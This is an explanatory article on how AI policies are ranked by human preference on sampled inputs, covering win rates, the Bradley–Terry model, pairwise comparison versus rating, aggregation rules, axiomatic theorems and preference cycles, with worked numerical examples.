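# Ranking AI policies by human preference on sampled inputs

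## What does it mean to rank AI policies by human preference?

Ranking AI policies by human preference means deciding which of two AI systems is better by asking people which one's outputs they prefer. Here, a policy is anything that maps inputs to outputs, possibly with some randomness. A chatbot is a policy, and so is the program that steers a simulated robot. Developers use the method to choose between finished systems. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, also use it to define what counts as an improvement in a system.

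Suppose we want to compare two question-answering assistants, A and B. Someone types a question (the input), and each assistant writes an answer (its output). A person, called the judge, reads the question and both answers and says which answer they prefer. We learn little from one question, since A may be good at recipes but bad at tax. So we draw questions at random from an input distribution, which gives each possible question a probability of being drawn.

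The win rate of A against B is then:

W(A, B) = the average, over inputs x, outputs a from A and outputs b from B, of the probability that the judge prefers a to b, given x

A tie counts as half a win for each assistant, so W(B, A) always equals 1 − W(A, B). A is better than B, in this sense, when W(A, B) is above one half, so the two assistants can't each be better than the other.

Suppose the distribution contains three equally likely questions: how long to boil an egg, how to word a note to a noisy neighbour, and whether two medicines are safe together. On the egg question, policy A gives a short answer half the time and a long one otherwise. The judge prefers the short answer to policy B's with probability 0.9 and the long one with probability 0.7, so A scores 0.8. A scores 0.6 on the note. On the medicines, the judge prefers A's answer 20% of the time and has no preference 10% of the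 time. A tie counts as half, so A scores 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. A's average score is 0.55, which is above 0.5, so A ranks above B.

If half of the questions are instead about medicines and a quarter are about each of the other topics, A's win rate drops to 0.475 and B is better, although neither the assistants nor the judge changed. The first result is also uncomfortable because A wins overall despite losing on the one question where a bad answer could hurt somebody.

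Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, offer a formal justification for averaging in this way. They set two conditions that a numerical evaluation of a policy must meet to rest on preference data alone. First, in the simplest case, with one input, one output from the policy and one output from the anchor (the fixed policy that others are compared against), the evaluation must rise with the probability that the judge prefers the policy's output. Second, every case must count in proportion to how often it occurs. If a policy behaves like one system 30% of the time and like another 70% of the time, its evaluation must be 30% of the first system's evaluation plus 70% of the second's. The same rule applies to mixtures of inputs and of anchors.

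Zhang and Ranganath prove that only a form of win rate meets both conditions. The theorem still leaves a choice, because it allows any strictly increasing function of the preference probability inside the average. A function that magnifies differences between probabilities near certainty will favour different policies from one that leaves them unchanged. Someone who thinks the medicines question should get more weight than its frequency gives it will reject the second condition.

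### Why define "better" and leave "good" alone?

Win rates can be computed without defining a good answer, which is much of their appeal to alignment researchers. Paul Christiano, who has written much of the theory here, argued in 2016 that the intended behaviour of a powerful AI system is very hard to define directly. A system that imitates people can't exceed them, which people want it to do, and one that takes whatever actions look good to people is limited by human judgment. Simple goals, such as making it unlikely that a bridge falls down, leave out most of what people care about, and stating everything they care about precisely would be a massive project. Consequences over decades also matter, but they are of little use as a practical target for machine learning.

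Christiano avoided having to describe ideal behaviour by defining a transformation that turns one policy into a better one, typically by using the weaker policy many times with human help. This still requires a meaning for "better". His standard was that people should be at least as happy with the better policy in any situation they think might arise in practice, which is stricter than a win rate above one half.

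People can often recognise what they want without being able to specify or demonstrate it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this ability to train a simulated hopping robot to do backflips. It is unclear how anyone would write a formula that rewards a good backflip, and a person cannot easily demonstrate one for a body of that shape. The researchers chose the better clip from pairs of one- to two-second videos. After 900 comparisons, in less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat the move. The researchers used the comparisons to train a policy rather than to rank finished ones, so the experiment supports the general idea more than it supports the win rate. A backflip is also easy to recognise, which is not true of everything people might want from a capable system.

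A relative definition has an obvious price. A win rate of 0.9 is compatible with both assistants being terrible.

### Should judges compare or rate?

A judge could also score each answer out of ten, and the assistant with the higher average would win. In *Optimizing with comparisons*, Christiano writes that rating a single action between 0 and 1 feels very hard when he imagines doing it, because his evaluation depends on what the system is capable of and what else it could have done. Picking the better of two actions feels much easier to him.

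He also sees a technical difficulty with marks. The judge has to be sensitive to slight differences in quality for marks to reflect small improvements, but that sensitivity makes it harder to apply the same scale every time. The problem seems worst early in training, when all the outputs are bad and would get similar marks near the bottom of the scale.

Another argument is that estimating each option separately adds noise to the comparison. In Christiano's *Estimates vs. head-to-head comparisons*, Alice and Bob have a year to choose between two interventions, X and Y, that both reduce carbon emissions. Alice estimates the reduction from X and multiplies it by her estimate of how much a unit of reduction improves people's lives. Bob does the same for Y. For illustration, suppose X saves 110 tonnes and Y saves 100, and both estimate this correctly, but Alice values a tonne at 0.8 and Bob at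 1.2. They report 88 and 120, so they pick Y, the worse option. Their estimates may well be unbiased, but the decision is still needlessly random, because a tonne is worth the same under either option and its value shouldn't affect the choice.

Christiano doubts that having a single judge make both estimates would avoid this, since he gets different results when he estimates the same thing twice without remembering his first answer. A commenter on the essay cites some evidence from Vul and Pashler (2008), who asked people the same trivia question twice, two weeks apart. Averaging one person's two answers improved accuracy by a third as much as asking a second person would, so part of the noise comes from variation in a single person's estimates.

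Two answers to the same question have the same reader and the same stakes, so a judge comparing them side by side can ignore those factors. This weakens another objection, that real options rarely share an intermediate quantity so neatly. The objection has some merit when the choice is between, say, health programmes and schools.

The measurements mostly support asking people to compare rather than to score. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments with 100 online workers each. Some workers gave numbers, such as the distance between two cities, while others saw the same questions in pairs and said which number was larger. After the numbers were converted into orderings, the direct comparisons had fewer errors in all seven tasks. They also took less time. For city distances, the error rate was 17% with comparisons and 46% with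 numbers. For product taglines, which have no true ranking, "error" means disagreement between workers, and the rates were closer, at 29% with comparisons and 31% with numbers.

Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by scoring each and then subtracting. If people did, direct comparisons should be no more accurate than orderings taken from scores.

Results are similar for matters of taste. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts both rate and compare 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three categories. The experts' coefficient of agreement was 0.795 when they compared paintings and 0.697 when they rated them, where 1 means identical rankings. They made far more comparisons than ratings, which could have explained the gap, but it persisted when the researchers equalised the number of judgments. *Modeling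 Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), a study with eight participants, also reports that people worked faster and agreed more when comparing than when rating.

In the robot study, Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also used simulated feedback to test how well the algorithm learned from each format. It learned much better from comparisons on the robotics tasks, but neither format was consistently better on Atari games.

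Agreement between judges is only indirect evidence of quality, though, and the two formats may not measure the same thing. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes a test in which annotators gave marks from 1 to 7 to answers shown in pairs. On 500 comparisons, the order implied by these marks was inconsistent 58% of the time with the marks that annotators had given to answers shown singly. The proposed explanation is that people attend to different qualities of an answer when they see another beside it. If so, the lower noise of comparisons doesn't show that they measure the right qualities.

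### The case for ratings

A choice between two items yields one bit, while a score from 0 to 100 can carry much more. Shah and colleagues compared the two formats in a model where each item has a true quality and each judgment adds random error. With n scores spread evenly over d items, the best achievable worst-case squared error per item is dσ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the error in a single score. For comparisons, the error depends on d and n in the same way, but the variance of the comparison noise replaces σ² and there is an extra factor that the theorem bounds only loosely. So comparisons estimate quality more accurately than scores only when their noise is low enough. Shah and colleagues advise trying both formats on a few items with known answers.

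Even badly calibrated scores contain information. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) allows every reviewer to distort the scale arbitrarily, and still constructs estimators from the raw scores that beat any estimator using only the rankings those scores imply. But this result concerns rankings extracted from scores, and does not cover the case Shah and colleagues measured, where people judge more accurately because they were asked to compare.

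Ratings also supply a fixed scale. Zhao and colleagues needed one to turn their experts' comparisons into usable scores, and they took it from paintings whose ratings the experts closely agreed on. Without these reference points, the average gap between the scores produced by two standard methods rose from 0.157 to 0.282 on a five-point scale.

Sometimes an absolute verdict is more natural than a ranking. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) examined whether a chatbot's reply was a reasonable continuation of a dialogue. In a pilot, annotators struggled to rank reasonable replies consistently, so the study used a yes-or-no question instead.

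The most serious objection is that a win rate ignores how much better one response is than another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example in which model A fixes a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, while model B wins two other prompts on style, each worth 0.2. A's win rate is only one third, but A is plainly the better model because its improvement is worth 100 and B's total 0.4.

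Their proof that wins and losses cannot always reveal the preferred model uses two developers who agree, for every prompt, on which answer is better. Model A is better on one prompt and model B on another, but the developers disagree about which prompt matters more, so one prefers A overall and the other prefers B. Both produce the same record of wins and losses. Any procedure that uses only this record must therefore choose the same model for both developers, which will be the wrong model for one of them.

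As a remedy, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to get one answer instead of another, for more than 25,000 pairs. The labellers reported that this took 6–10% longer than simply choosing an answer. In one test, the two models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say directly which model they preferred overall. Training on the stated payments favoured that model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on wins alone. No money changed hands, so there is some doubt about what the stated amounts mean. Because the labellers still saw two answers side by side, the result supports asking how much better one answer is, but does not particularly support scoring answers in isolation.

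### Can comparisons reveal how much better?

Many researchers try to recover the size of a preference from plain choices, and the usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each item, whether a single output or a whole policy, has a score s, a number for its quality. The probability of preferring one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores, through the logistic function:

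P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A)))

With equal scores, each option has a one-half chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises that chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 to about 88%. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so only the differences between scores matter. In practice, researchers mostly use the model to estimate scores from recorded choices. Christiano and colleagues did this with their video clips, assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random, because people occasionally make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

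The model makes specific predictions about pairs that no judge has seen. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1) and B beats C 70% of the time (about 2.33 to 1). Because score differences add, the odds multiply, so A should beat C at odds of 3.5 to 1, or about 78% of the time.

Whitfill and Slocum object that the frequency of a preference is a poor guide to its importance. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and accurate health information to dangerous advice. Both preferences are near 100%, so the model scores the two improvements as equally large. Preference datasets also usually contain only one comparison of any given pair, so they don't show how often people prefer one answer to the other.

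The 78% is an assumption about the judge, as Zhang and Ranganath point out. A judge who picks A over C 65% or 90% of the time still ranks the three in the same order but does not fit the model.

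## How do preferences on single inputs add up to a verdict?

After a judge compares two assistants on every question, someone still has to combine the results. Win rate is one way to do this, but other reasonable ways can give the opposite verdict.

Suppose again that people are equally likely to ask about boiling an egg, wording a note and combining two medicines. This time each assistant always gives the same answer to the same question, and we somehow know every answer's score:

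| | Egg | Note | Medicines | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 6 | 2.67 |

A is 2 points better on the egg question and on the note, and B is 6 points better on the medicines.

### Five rules for combining comparisons

The strictest rule is dominance. In *Capability amplification*, Christiano (2019) writes A ⪰ B when A leaves people at least as happy as B does in every situation that might arise. Neither assistant dominates here, since each gives the better answer to at least one input.

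Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, comments on the essay that this sounds like a partial order, an ordering that leaves some pairs unranked. It could easily leave most pairs unranked. If A has a 90% chance of being at least as good as B on any one input, independently of the others, the chance that it is at least as good on all 100 of 100 inputs is about 1 in 38,000.

The unranked pairs cause a problem in Christiano's own theory. He wants to know which policies people can reach by amplification, his name for the step that turns a policy A into a better policy A⁺. He counts a policy C as reachable from A if A⁺ ⪰ C, or if a chain of such steps leads from A to C. He then restates the condition as a requirement that each policy in the chain be no better than the amplification of the previous one. Shah points out that the two conditions differ. If A⁺ is better on eggs and C is better on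 medicines, C is no better than A⁺, but A⁺ isn't at least as good as C either.

Establishing dominance doesn't require knowing how often each question comes up. If both policies give fixed answers and A dominates B, A does at least as well under every input distribution. A win rate, by contrast, can flip when the same questions become more or less common. Discovering a new situation where B does better can end A's dominance, but B would then dominate A only if the two policies were tied on everything else.

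Another commenter, Hoagy, suggests requiring only that people be at least as happy with A on average over the situations they expect, and admits that this is much weaker. The requirement is also ambiguous, because one could average several different things.

The crudest method is to count the inputs on which the judge prefers each policy, weighting each input by its probability. A wins on two of the three questions, so A ranks higher. Win rate also accounts for how reliably the judge prefers one answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judge prefers A's answer about 88% of the time on the egg question, 88% on the note and 0.2% on the medicines, which averages to about 59%, so A still ranks higher.

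These two rules can disagree only if the answers or the judge's preferences vary on the same input. If the judge prefers A 55% of the time on two inputs and 5% of the time on a third, A wins on most inputs, but its average win rate is 38%.

One could also average the scores themselves. B is then better, by 2.67 to 2.

The last rule compares how useful policies are in projects, rather than comparing their individual outputs. In *The Steering Problem*, an essay abridged from a 2014 document, Christiano compares a program with a human called Hugh. The program passes the test for a task if people can efficiently convert every project that uses Hugh, or a simulation of him, to accomplish that task into one that uses the program instead. The new project shouldn't take much longer, use much more computation or human labour, or have significant additional side effects. Christiano calls a program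 that passes "more useful" than Hugh for that task, but "at least as useful" is closer to what the test measures, because an exact copy of Hugh would also pass. The same test can compare two policies if policy B takes Hugh's place.

The scores in the table don't show whether A can replace B in this sense. A medical helpline built on B probably couldn't switch to A, but a recipe site probably could. Christiano handles this by defining usefulness separately for each task. He then informally calls a program as useful as Hugh if it is as useful for the tasks people care about most.

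| Rule | Ranks every pair? | Transitive? | Uses strength of preference? | Better assistant in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | No | Yes, if the judge is consistent on each input | No | Neither |
| Winning on most inputs | Yes | No | No | A |
| Win rate | Yes | No | Only how often the judge prefers an output | A |
| Average score | Yes | Yes | Yes | B |
| Substitution | No | Roughly | Only through the cost of switching | Depends on the task |

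A rule is transitive if, whenever it ranks A above B and B above C, it also ranks A above C. Ranking policies by which one wins on most inputs, or by win rate, can produce cycles even when the judge's preferences on each input are consistent. Substitution is only roughly transitive because the test tolerates small losses, which accumulate. If each switch may make a project 10% more expensive, ten switches in a row can make it 2.6 times as expensive.

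### When better answers don't make a better replacement

Dominance and substitution are both demanding standards, but a policy can meet the first without meeting the second. In amplification, for example, Christiano allows the amplified policy up to a day to do what the original policy does in one second. If its answers are better in every situation, it dominates the original, but a project that needs a thousand answers an hour can't use it.

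A policy can also lose every comparison and still pass the substitution test. For example, if an assistant always answered correctly but spelled every word backwards, a judge would prefer almost any sensible rival on every question. A software project could still use that assistant after adding one line of code to reverse the spelling.

Chris Leong raises a similar worry in the comments on Christiano's essay. A policy that ranks lower might become better than its rival once people amplify it, so always keeping the higher-ranked policy could be a mistake.

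A policy that spells its answers backwards matters little in practice to someone choosing an assistant to talk to, because they have to read the answers as they come. A company that builds other software around a policy has more reason to care how easily an output can be repaired and what it cost to produce. A judge who sees two outputs side by side doesn't know either.

### What a win leaves out

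A wins 59% of the comparisons despite its lower average score because the logistic function limits how much a large lead can raise the chance of winning. A lead of 2 points gives an answer an 88% chance of winning, and a lead of 6 points raises that only to 99.8%. If B's answer about the medicines scored 600 instead of 6, A's win rate would still be 59%.

Whitfill and Slocum ran a survey that asked people how much they would pay for a better answer. One prompt was a question about common data structures, and the worse response was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". Another was about the term "nuclear family", and both responses were accurate, but one was more formal and informative. The value of getting the better response was 6.34 for the first prompt and 0.13 for the second, yet a record of plain choices contains one win for each.

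Win rate and average score can disagree even on a single question if a policy's answers vary. Suppose policy B's answer always scores 1, while policy A's scores 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. A's average score is 2, twice B's, but its win rate is about 42%. Which policy is better depends on whether A's occasional excellent answers make up for its usual poor ones, and the win rate doesn't measure that.

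Preferences on single inputs don't by themselves justify averaging scores, so Whitfill and Slocum adapt an argument from decision theory. They begin with a developer's preferences over whole models and impose four conditions. Completeness means the developer can rank any two models. Transitivity means that a developer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity rules out answers so bad that no improvement elsewhere, however likely, could make up for a tiny chance of them. Independence means that a developer who prefers A to B also prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C.

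Whitfill and Slocum show that these conditions hold exactly when there is a score r(x, y) for each output y to each input x, such that the developer prefers whichever model π has the higher value of

the sum, over all inputs x and outputs y, of π(y | x) × r(x, y)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model produces output y for input x. There is no separate term for how often each input occurs, so r has to account for both the input's frequency and its importance.

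The original theorem is about choosing between acts whose outcomes depend on the state of the world, just as a model's response depends on the prompt. Economists often also assume that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Whitfill and Slocum leave this assumption out because it is clearly false for responses to prompts. For example, "Eight minutes" is a fine answer to the egg question but a useless one to the question about medicines.

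Two sets of scores rank all models identically exactly when one set equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus an amount that can differ from input to input. Adding 10 to the score of every answer about eggs doesn't change the ranking, since both assistants gain equally. But doubling only the egg scores increases A's lead on eggs from 2 to 4, and the two assistants now tie overall.

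A point on the egg question therefore has to be worth as much as a point on the medicines question. Comparisons within one question can't show that it is. Zhao and colleagues note the same limit in their work on paintings, where experts' pairwise choices gave scores in arbitrary units that couldn't be compared across categories.

The Bradley–Terry model gets its apparent common unit by treating the frequency of a preference as its strength. Whitfill and Slocum object to this and have some evidence against it. On their reading, Bradley–Terry implies that the differences in value between answers should follow a logistic distribution, but the payments people stated were more concentrated around the middle, with fewer extreme values. They also trained one model on stated payments and another on plain choices, then used both to predict payments for pairs that were in neither model's training data.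 The payment-trained model's mean squared error was 56% smaller. That model was trained on the quantity it was tested on, which can exaggerate the gap. Still, if choices already contained the strength of people's preferences, the two errors should have been closer.

### Zhang and Ranganath's theorem

Whitfill and Slocum derive average score from a developer's preferences over models, while Zhang and Ranganath derive a form of win rate from a judge's choices between outputs.

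Let p be the probability that the judge prefers policy π's output y to the anchor's output y′ on input x. Zhang and Ranganath's first condition, preference-consistency, requires the evaluation to rise strictly with p when only one x, one y and one y′ are possible. Their second condition, prevalence-consistency, is the rule about mixtures.

The theorem is that an evaluation meets both conditions only if it has the form

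V(π) = the average, over inputs x, outputs y from π and outputs y′ from the anchor, of h(p)

where h is a strictly increasing function. If h(p) = p, this is the ordinary win rate against the anchor.

The proof uses the fact that any comparison between policies is a mixture of simple cases, each with one input and one output from each policy. Suppose there is one question, the anchor always gives the same answer, and π gives answer y₁ 60% of the time and y₂ 40% of the time. By prevalence-consistency, π's evaluation is 0.6 times the evaluation of always giving y₁ plus 0.4 times that of always giving y₂. By preference-consistency, those two evaluations are h(p₁) and h(p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the chances that the judge prefers each answer to the anchor's. So π's evaluation is 0.6h(p₁) + 0.4h(p₂). The same steps work for any number of inputs and outputs. Conversely, any average of this form meets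 both conditions.

The proof covers discrete distributions. This is enough for a chatbot, since there are only countably many possible texts, but extending the proof to a robot that can move its joints by any amount would require a further argument.

V assigns a number to each policy, so a ranking by V has no cycles as long as the anchor stays the same. Changing the anchor can reverse the ranking, though. With B as the anchor, A's win rate is 59% and B's is 50%, because B ties with itself. If the anchor is instead a third assistant whose answers all score 0, then under the Bradley–Terry model A's win rate is 78.8% and B's is 79.3%, so B is narrowly ahead.

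### Should everyone accept the two conditions?

Prevalence-consistency amounts to requiring the evaluation to be linear in mixtures, which excludes any rule based on a policy's worst performance. Suppose policy P has a 90% chance of beating the anchor on eggs and a 30% chance on medicines, and policy Q has the reverse. A worst-case rule gives each policy 30%, so prevalence-consistency requires that a policy that tosses a coin to decide whether to answer as P or as Q also get 30%. But that policy has a 60% chance on both questions, so the worst-case rule gives it 60%.

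One argument for linearity here is that every answer the coin-tossing policy gives is one that P or Q would have given. The case for the worst-case rule is stronger when nobody knows which questions people will ask, because P would do badly if most of them were about medicines, and the coin-tossing policy protects against that. People worried about rare disasters also have reason to consider more than averages.

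The condition also excludes medians and other quantiles, because they can jump after a small change in what people ask, while an average changes gradually. Suppose a policy has a 90% chance of winning on questions about recipes and a 10% chance on questions about medicines. If the share of recipe questions falls from 60% to 40%, with the rest about medicines, the median falls from 90% to 10%, while the average falls from 58% to 42%.

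Christiano's *The Steering Problem* combines the two approaches. A learning system that acts in the world matches Hugh if, after any sequence of observations, its expected performance from then on is at least as good as his. It has to meet the standard after every history, but chance events after that point can average out. A ranking based on this standard wouldn't be linear in mixtures of histories.

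Preference-consistency also makes the less obvious assumption that the same h applies to every input. A 70% preference on the egg question has to count as much as a 70% preference on the medicines question, apart from how often people ask them. *MallowsPO* (2024), a paper on training language models, proposes an objective that breaks this rule. It multiplies a function of p by a factor that depends on how widely people's preferences vary on that prompt, so no single function of p can reproduce it.

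Giving the medicines question extra weight has the same effect on a win rate as drawing it more often, so someone who accepts the theorem can still weight it more heavily by changing the input distribution. They would then have to admit that the distribution reflects what matters as well as what people ask.

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem and Zhang and Ranganath's both lead to averages, since independence plays roughly the same role in the first as prevalence-consistency does in the second. Their deepest disagreement is about preference-consistency, which gives equal value to any two improvements that judges prefer equally often. Whitfill and Slocum's comparison between fixing a spelling mistake and fixing dangerous health advice is a direct counterexample for anyone who thinks the second improvement is worth more. Zhang and Ranganath's theorem identifies the best one can do with choice probabilities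 alone, but doesn't show that choice probabilities are enough.

### Which function should go inside the average?

The choice of h can reverse a verdict. In the example with A and B, the judge's probabilities of preferring A are about 0.88, 0.88 and 0.002. If h(p) = p, the average is 0.59, which is above the tie value of 0.5, so A is better.

Now let h be the logit, which is the logarithm of the odds:

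h(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

The logit is the inverse of the logistic function, so under the Bradley–Terry model the logit of p equals the score of A's answer minus the score of B's. The three values are 2, 2 and −6. Their average, −0.67, equals A's average score minus B's. A tie would give 0, so B is better.

If the judge fits the Bradley–Terry model, averaging the logit gives the policy's average score minus the anchor's. Changing the anchor shifts every policy's result by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. For example, B leads A by 0.67 whether the anchor is B or the assistant whose answers all score 0.

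So average score is a form of win rate under this model, and the disagreement between the two rules is about which h to use. The rule of winning on most inputs almost belongs to the same family. If the answers are fixed, it corresponds to an h that jumps at one half and is flat elsewhere. The theorem excludes this h because it isn't strictly increasing, but a very steep curve around one half gives nearly the same results.

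One weakness of the logit is that it recovers scores only if the Bradley–Terry model is true. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes a parallel result by Azar and colleagues about training. With the logit, their general objective has the same optimum as direct preference optimisation, a common way to train language models on people's choices, but only under the Bradley–Terry model. With h(p) = p instead, the objective doesn't depend on that model.

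The logit is also very sensitive to probabilities near 0 and 1. Moving from 99% to 99.9% counts for as much as moving from 50% to 91%, yet it takes a great many judgments to tell 99% from 99.9%. If twenty judges out of twenty prefer the same answer, the observed proportion is 1 and its logit is infinite, so that one question would decide the comparison. Ordinary win rate avoids this because no question can contribute more than its own share. This limit helps when data are scarce, but it also hides B's large lead on the medicines.

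Comparing two policies places one more restriction on h, because some choices of h can make each policy worse than the other, or each better. It seems natural to call policy A better than the anchor B if A's evaluation is above h(½), the value for a tie. Suppose there are two equally likely questions, and the judge prefers A's answer 70% of the time on one and 30% on the other, so the policies are evenly matched. With h(p) = log p, A's evaluation is about −0.78, below the −0.69 for a tie. B's evaluation against A is also −0.78, so by this rule each policy is worse than the other. With h(p) = p², each is better than the other.

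To avoid this, h has to be symmetric about one half, so that a gain above one half exactly cancels an equal loss below it:

h(p) + h(1 − p) = 2h(½)

Both h(p) = p and the logit meet this condition. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, derive the same equation from a different problem, a game in which two players each choose a policy and the payoff is the average of h(p). They consider the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside it. When h is continuous and no two responses tie, the first player's best policy is guaranteed to use only responses from this group if and only if h satisfies the equation and h(p) < h(1/2) whenever p < 1/2.

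If one response beats all the others, Shi and colleagues need to assume much less about h. The game selects that response as long as h is at least h(½) for probabilities above one half and less than h(½) for probabilities below one half. The function doesn't have to be increasing. The shape of h matters little here because the players can choose the best response to each prompt separately. But someone choosing between two finished assistants has to take each one's weak answers along with its strong ones, and h determines how far the strong answers make up for the weak ones.

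Another way to get symmetry is to evaluate A against B, evaluate B against A, and subtract. This replaces h(p) with h(p) − h(1 − p), which is symmetric for any h. For h(p) = log p, the result is log p − log(1 − p), which is the logit again.

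## Can the comparisons contradict one another?

They can. Assistant A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, a pattern known as a cycle. It can happen even with a single judge who is perfectly consistent. Take the questions about eggs, notes and medicines again, all equally likely, and three assistants that always give the same answers:

| | Egg | Note | Medicines | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
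| A | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

A's answer scores 2 points higher than B's on the egg question and on the note, and 4 points lower on the medicines. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judge prefers A's answer about 88%, 88% and 2% of the time, which averages to 59%. B and C differ by the same three gaps in a different order, as do C and A. So A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 59% of the time, although all three have the same average score.

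The cycle comes from averaging the probabilities, not from the judge, whose choices follow one fixed score for each answer. Each assistant wins twice by a modest amount and loses once by a large amount, but under the logistic function a large loss lowers the average barely more than a modest one. Averaging the logits instead gives a three-way tie.

The Marquis de Condorcet described the same problem in elections in the eighteenth century. Most voters can prefer A to B, most can prefer B to C, and most can prefer C to A, even if each voter's ranking is consistent. Here the questions correspond to the voters. The order is A, B, C on the egg question; C, A, B on the note; and B, C, A on the medicines. So A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two questions out of three. Judges with different tastes can produce a cycle in the same way, and *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025)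 gives an example with three groups of annotators.

Comparing every assistant with a fixed anchor removes the cycle, but if the anchor is one of these three assistants, the one that beats it ranks first. C ranks first if the anchor is A, A if the anchor is B, and B if the anchor is C.

If every ordering of three policies were equally likely on each input, and we compared each pair only by which policy won more inputs, the chance of a cycle would approach about 9% as the number of inputs grew. With ten policies and 25 inputs, the chance that no policy beats all the others would be nearly one half. But good assistants tend to be good at most things, so cycles should be rarer in practice. They are rare in large elections. A database of 189 ranked elections in the United States between 2004 and 2022 contains only one.

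### Varying answers and shifting standards

Random outputs can produce a cycle on a single question. Suppose each assistant has three possible answers about the medicines and gives each one a third of the time. A's answers score 2, 4 and 9, B's score 1, 6 and 8, and C's score 3, 5 and 7. The judge always prefers the higher-scoring answer.

There are nine equally likely pairings of A's answers with B's. A's 9 beats all three of B's answers, while its 2 and 4 each beat only B's 1, so A wins five of the nine. B also wins five of nine against C, and C wins five of nine against A. All three have an average score of 5.

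This judge never makes a mistake, so better judges wouldn't remove the cycle. Under the Bradley–Terry model with the same scores, the cycle remains but is weaker, with win rates of 50.3%, 53.0% and 53.0%.

The strength of such cycles is limited. Given one answer from each assistant, a consistent judge can agree with at most two of the statements "A's is better than B's", "B's is better than C's" and "C's is better than A's". The three win rates therefore add up to at most 2, so they can't all exceed two thirds. If three assistants answered the same questions and each beat the next in the cycle 80% of the time, the judge would have to be inconsistent.

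A judge can be inconsistent in this way by weighing different qualities in different pairs, even if each choice seems sensible on its own. Suppose three answers score 7, 8 and 9 for accuracy, and 9, 8 and 7 for clarity. The judge picks the clearer answer when the accuracy scores differ by one point, and the more accurate answer when they differ by two. The first answer then beats the second and the second beats the third, both on clarity, but the third beats the first on accuracy.

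*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) lists three established explanations for cycles: comparison on several dimensions, correlated noise, and the pooling of several consistent orderings, as in the example with three questions. A system that scores each quality separately but then adds up the scores still can't represent a cycle because, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out, a single total always implies a consistent order.

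### How much consistency does a ranking need?

Since judges' choices involve chance, researchers state transitivity in terms of probabilities. There are two main versions, and both apply whenever W(A, B) and W(B, C) are at least ½:

Weak stochastic transitivity: W(A, C) ≥ ½

Strong stochastic transitivity: W(A, C) ≥ the larger of W(A, B) and W(B, C)

If the weak condition holds for every three policies, there are no cycles, and we can list the policies in an order where none loses to one further down. The strong condition also guarantees that if one policy beats another head to head, it does at least as well as the other against any third policy, so changing the anchor can create ties but can't reverse the ranking.

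Suppose again that A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. If A beats C 65% of the time, the weak condition holds and the order is A, B, C. But the strong condition fails, and with C as the anchor, B ranks above A, 70% to 65%. If A beats C 90% of the time, both conditions hold, but the results don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) states that models based on differences between scores satisfy the strong condition, which implies the weak one.

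Policies can form a cycle even when the judge follows a Bradley–Terry model, because the model's guarantee applies to outputs. In the example with three questions, the judge fits the model exactly on every question, so the strong condition holds on each one, but the win rates between the assistants violate even the weak condition. The guarantee would extend to policies if the judge ranked the assistants' answers in the same order on every question, because averaging would then preserve each inequality.

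This affects Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry score to each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that this lets the site rank models it has never compared directly, because if A beats B and B beats C, it estimates that A would beat C. If the site had compared only A with B and B with C in the example above, it would have predicted that A beats C 68% of the time, but A actually wins 41% of the time.

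We can sometimes find a best policy despite a cycle. A fourth assistant might beat all three in the cycle, which would make it the Condorcet winner. When no two options tie, the lack of a Condorcet winner implies a cycle, but *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) notes that cycles can also exist when there is a Condorcet winner.

### Is "no preference" the same as a tie?

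Counting "no preference" as half a win for each side treats the two answers as equally good. In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang describes options that are instead "on a par", which means we can compare them, but neither is better and they aren't equally good. Typically, each is better in some respects and their overall value is similar. Her examples include choosing between being a physician and being an architect. Another might be choosing between a blunt but thorough note to a noisy neighbour and a short, warm one.

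Chang distinguishes parity from incomparability, where no comparison is possible, and from uncertainty about which option is better. She thinks a chooser may flip a coin when the options are incomparable or the chooser is uncertain. When options are on a par, she thinks their parity never makes a coin flip permissible, although an outside reason such as saving time might.

We can tell parity from equality by improving one option slightly. Suppose the judge has no preference between notes A and B, and we then correct a typo in A. If A and B were equally good, the judge should prefer the corrected A to B. If they were on a par, the judge may still have no preference between B and the corrected A, while preferring the corrected A to the original.

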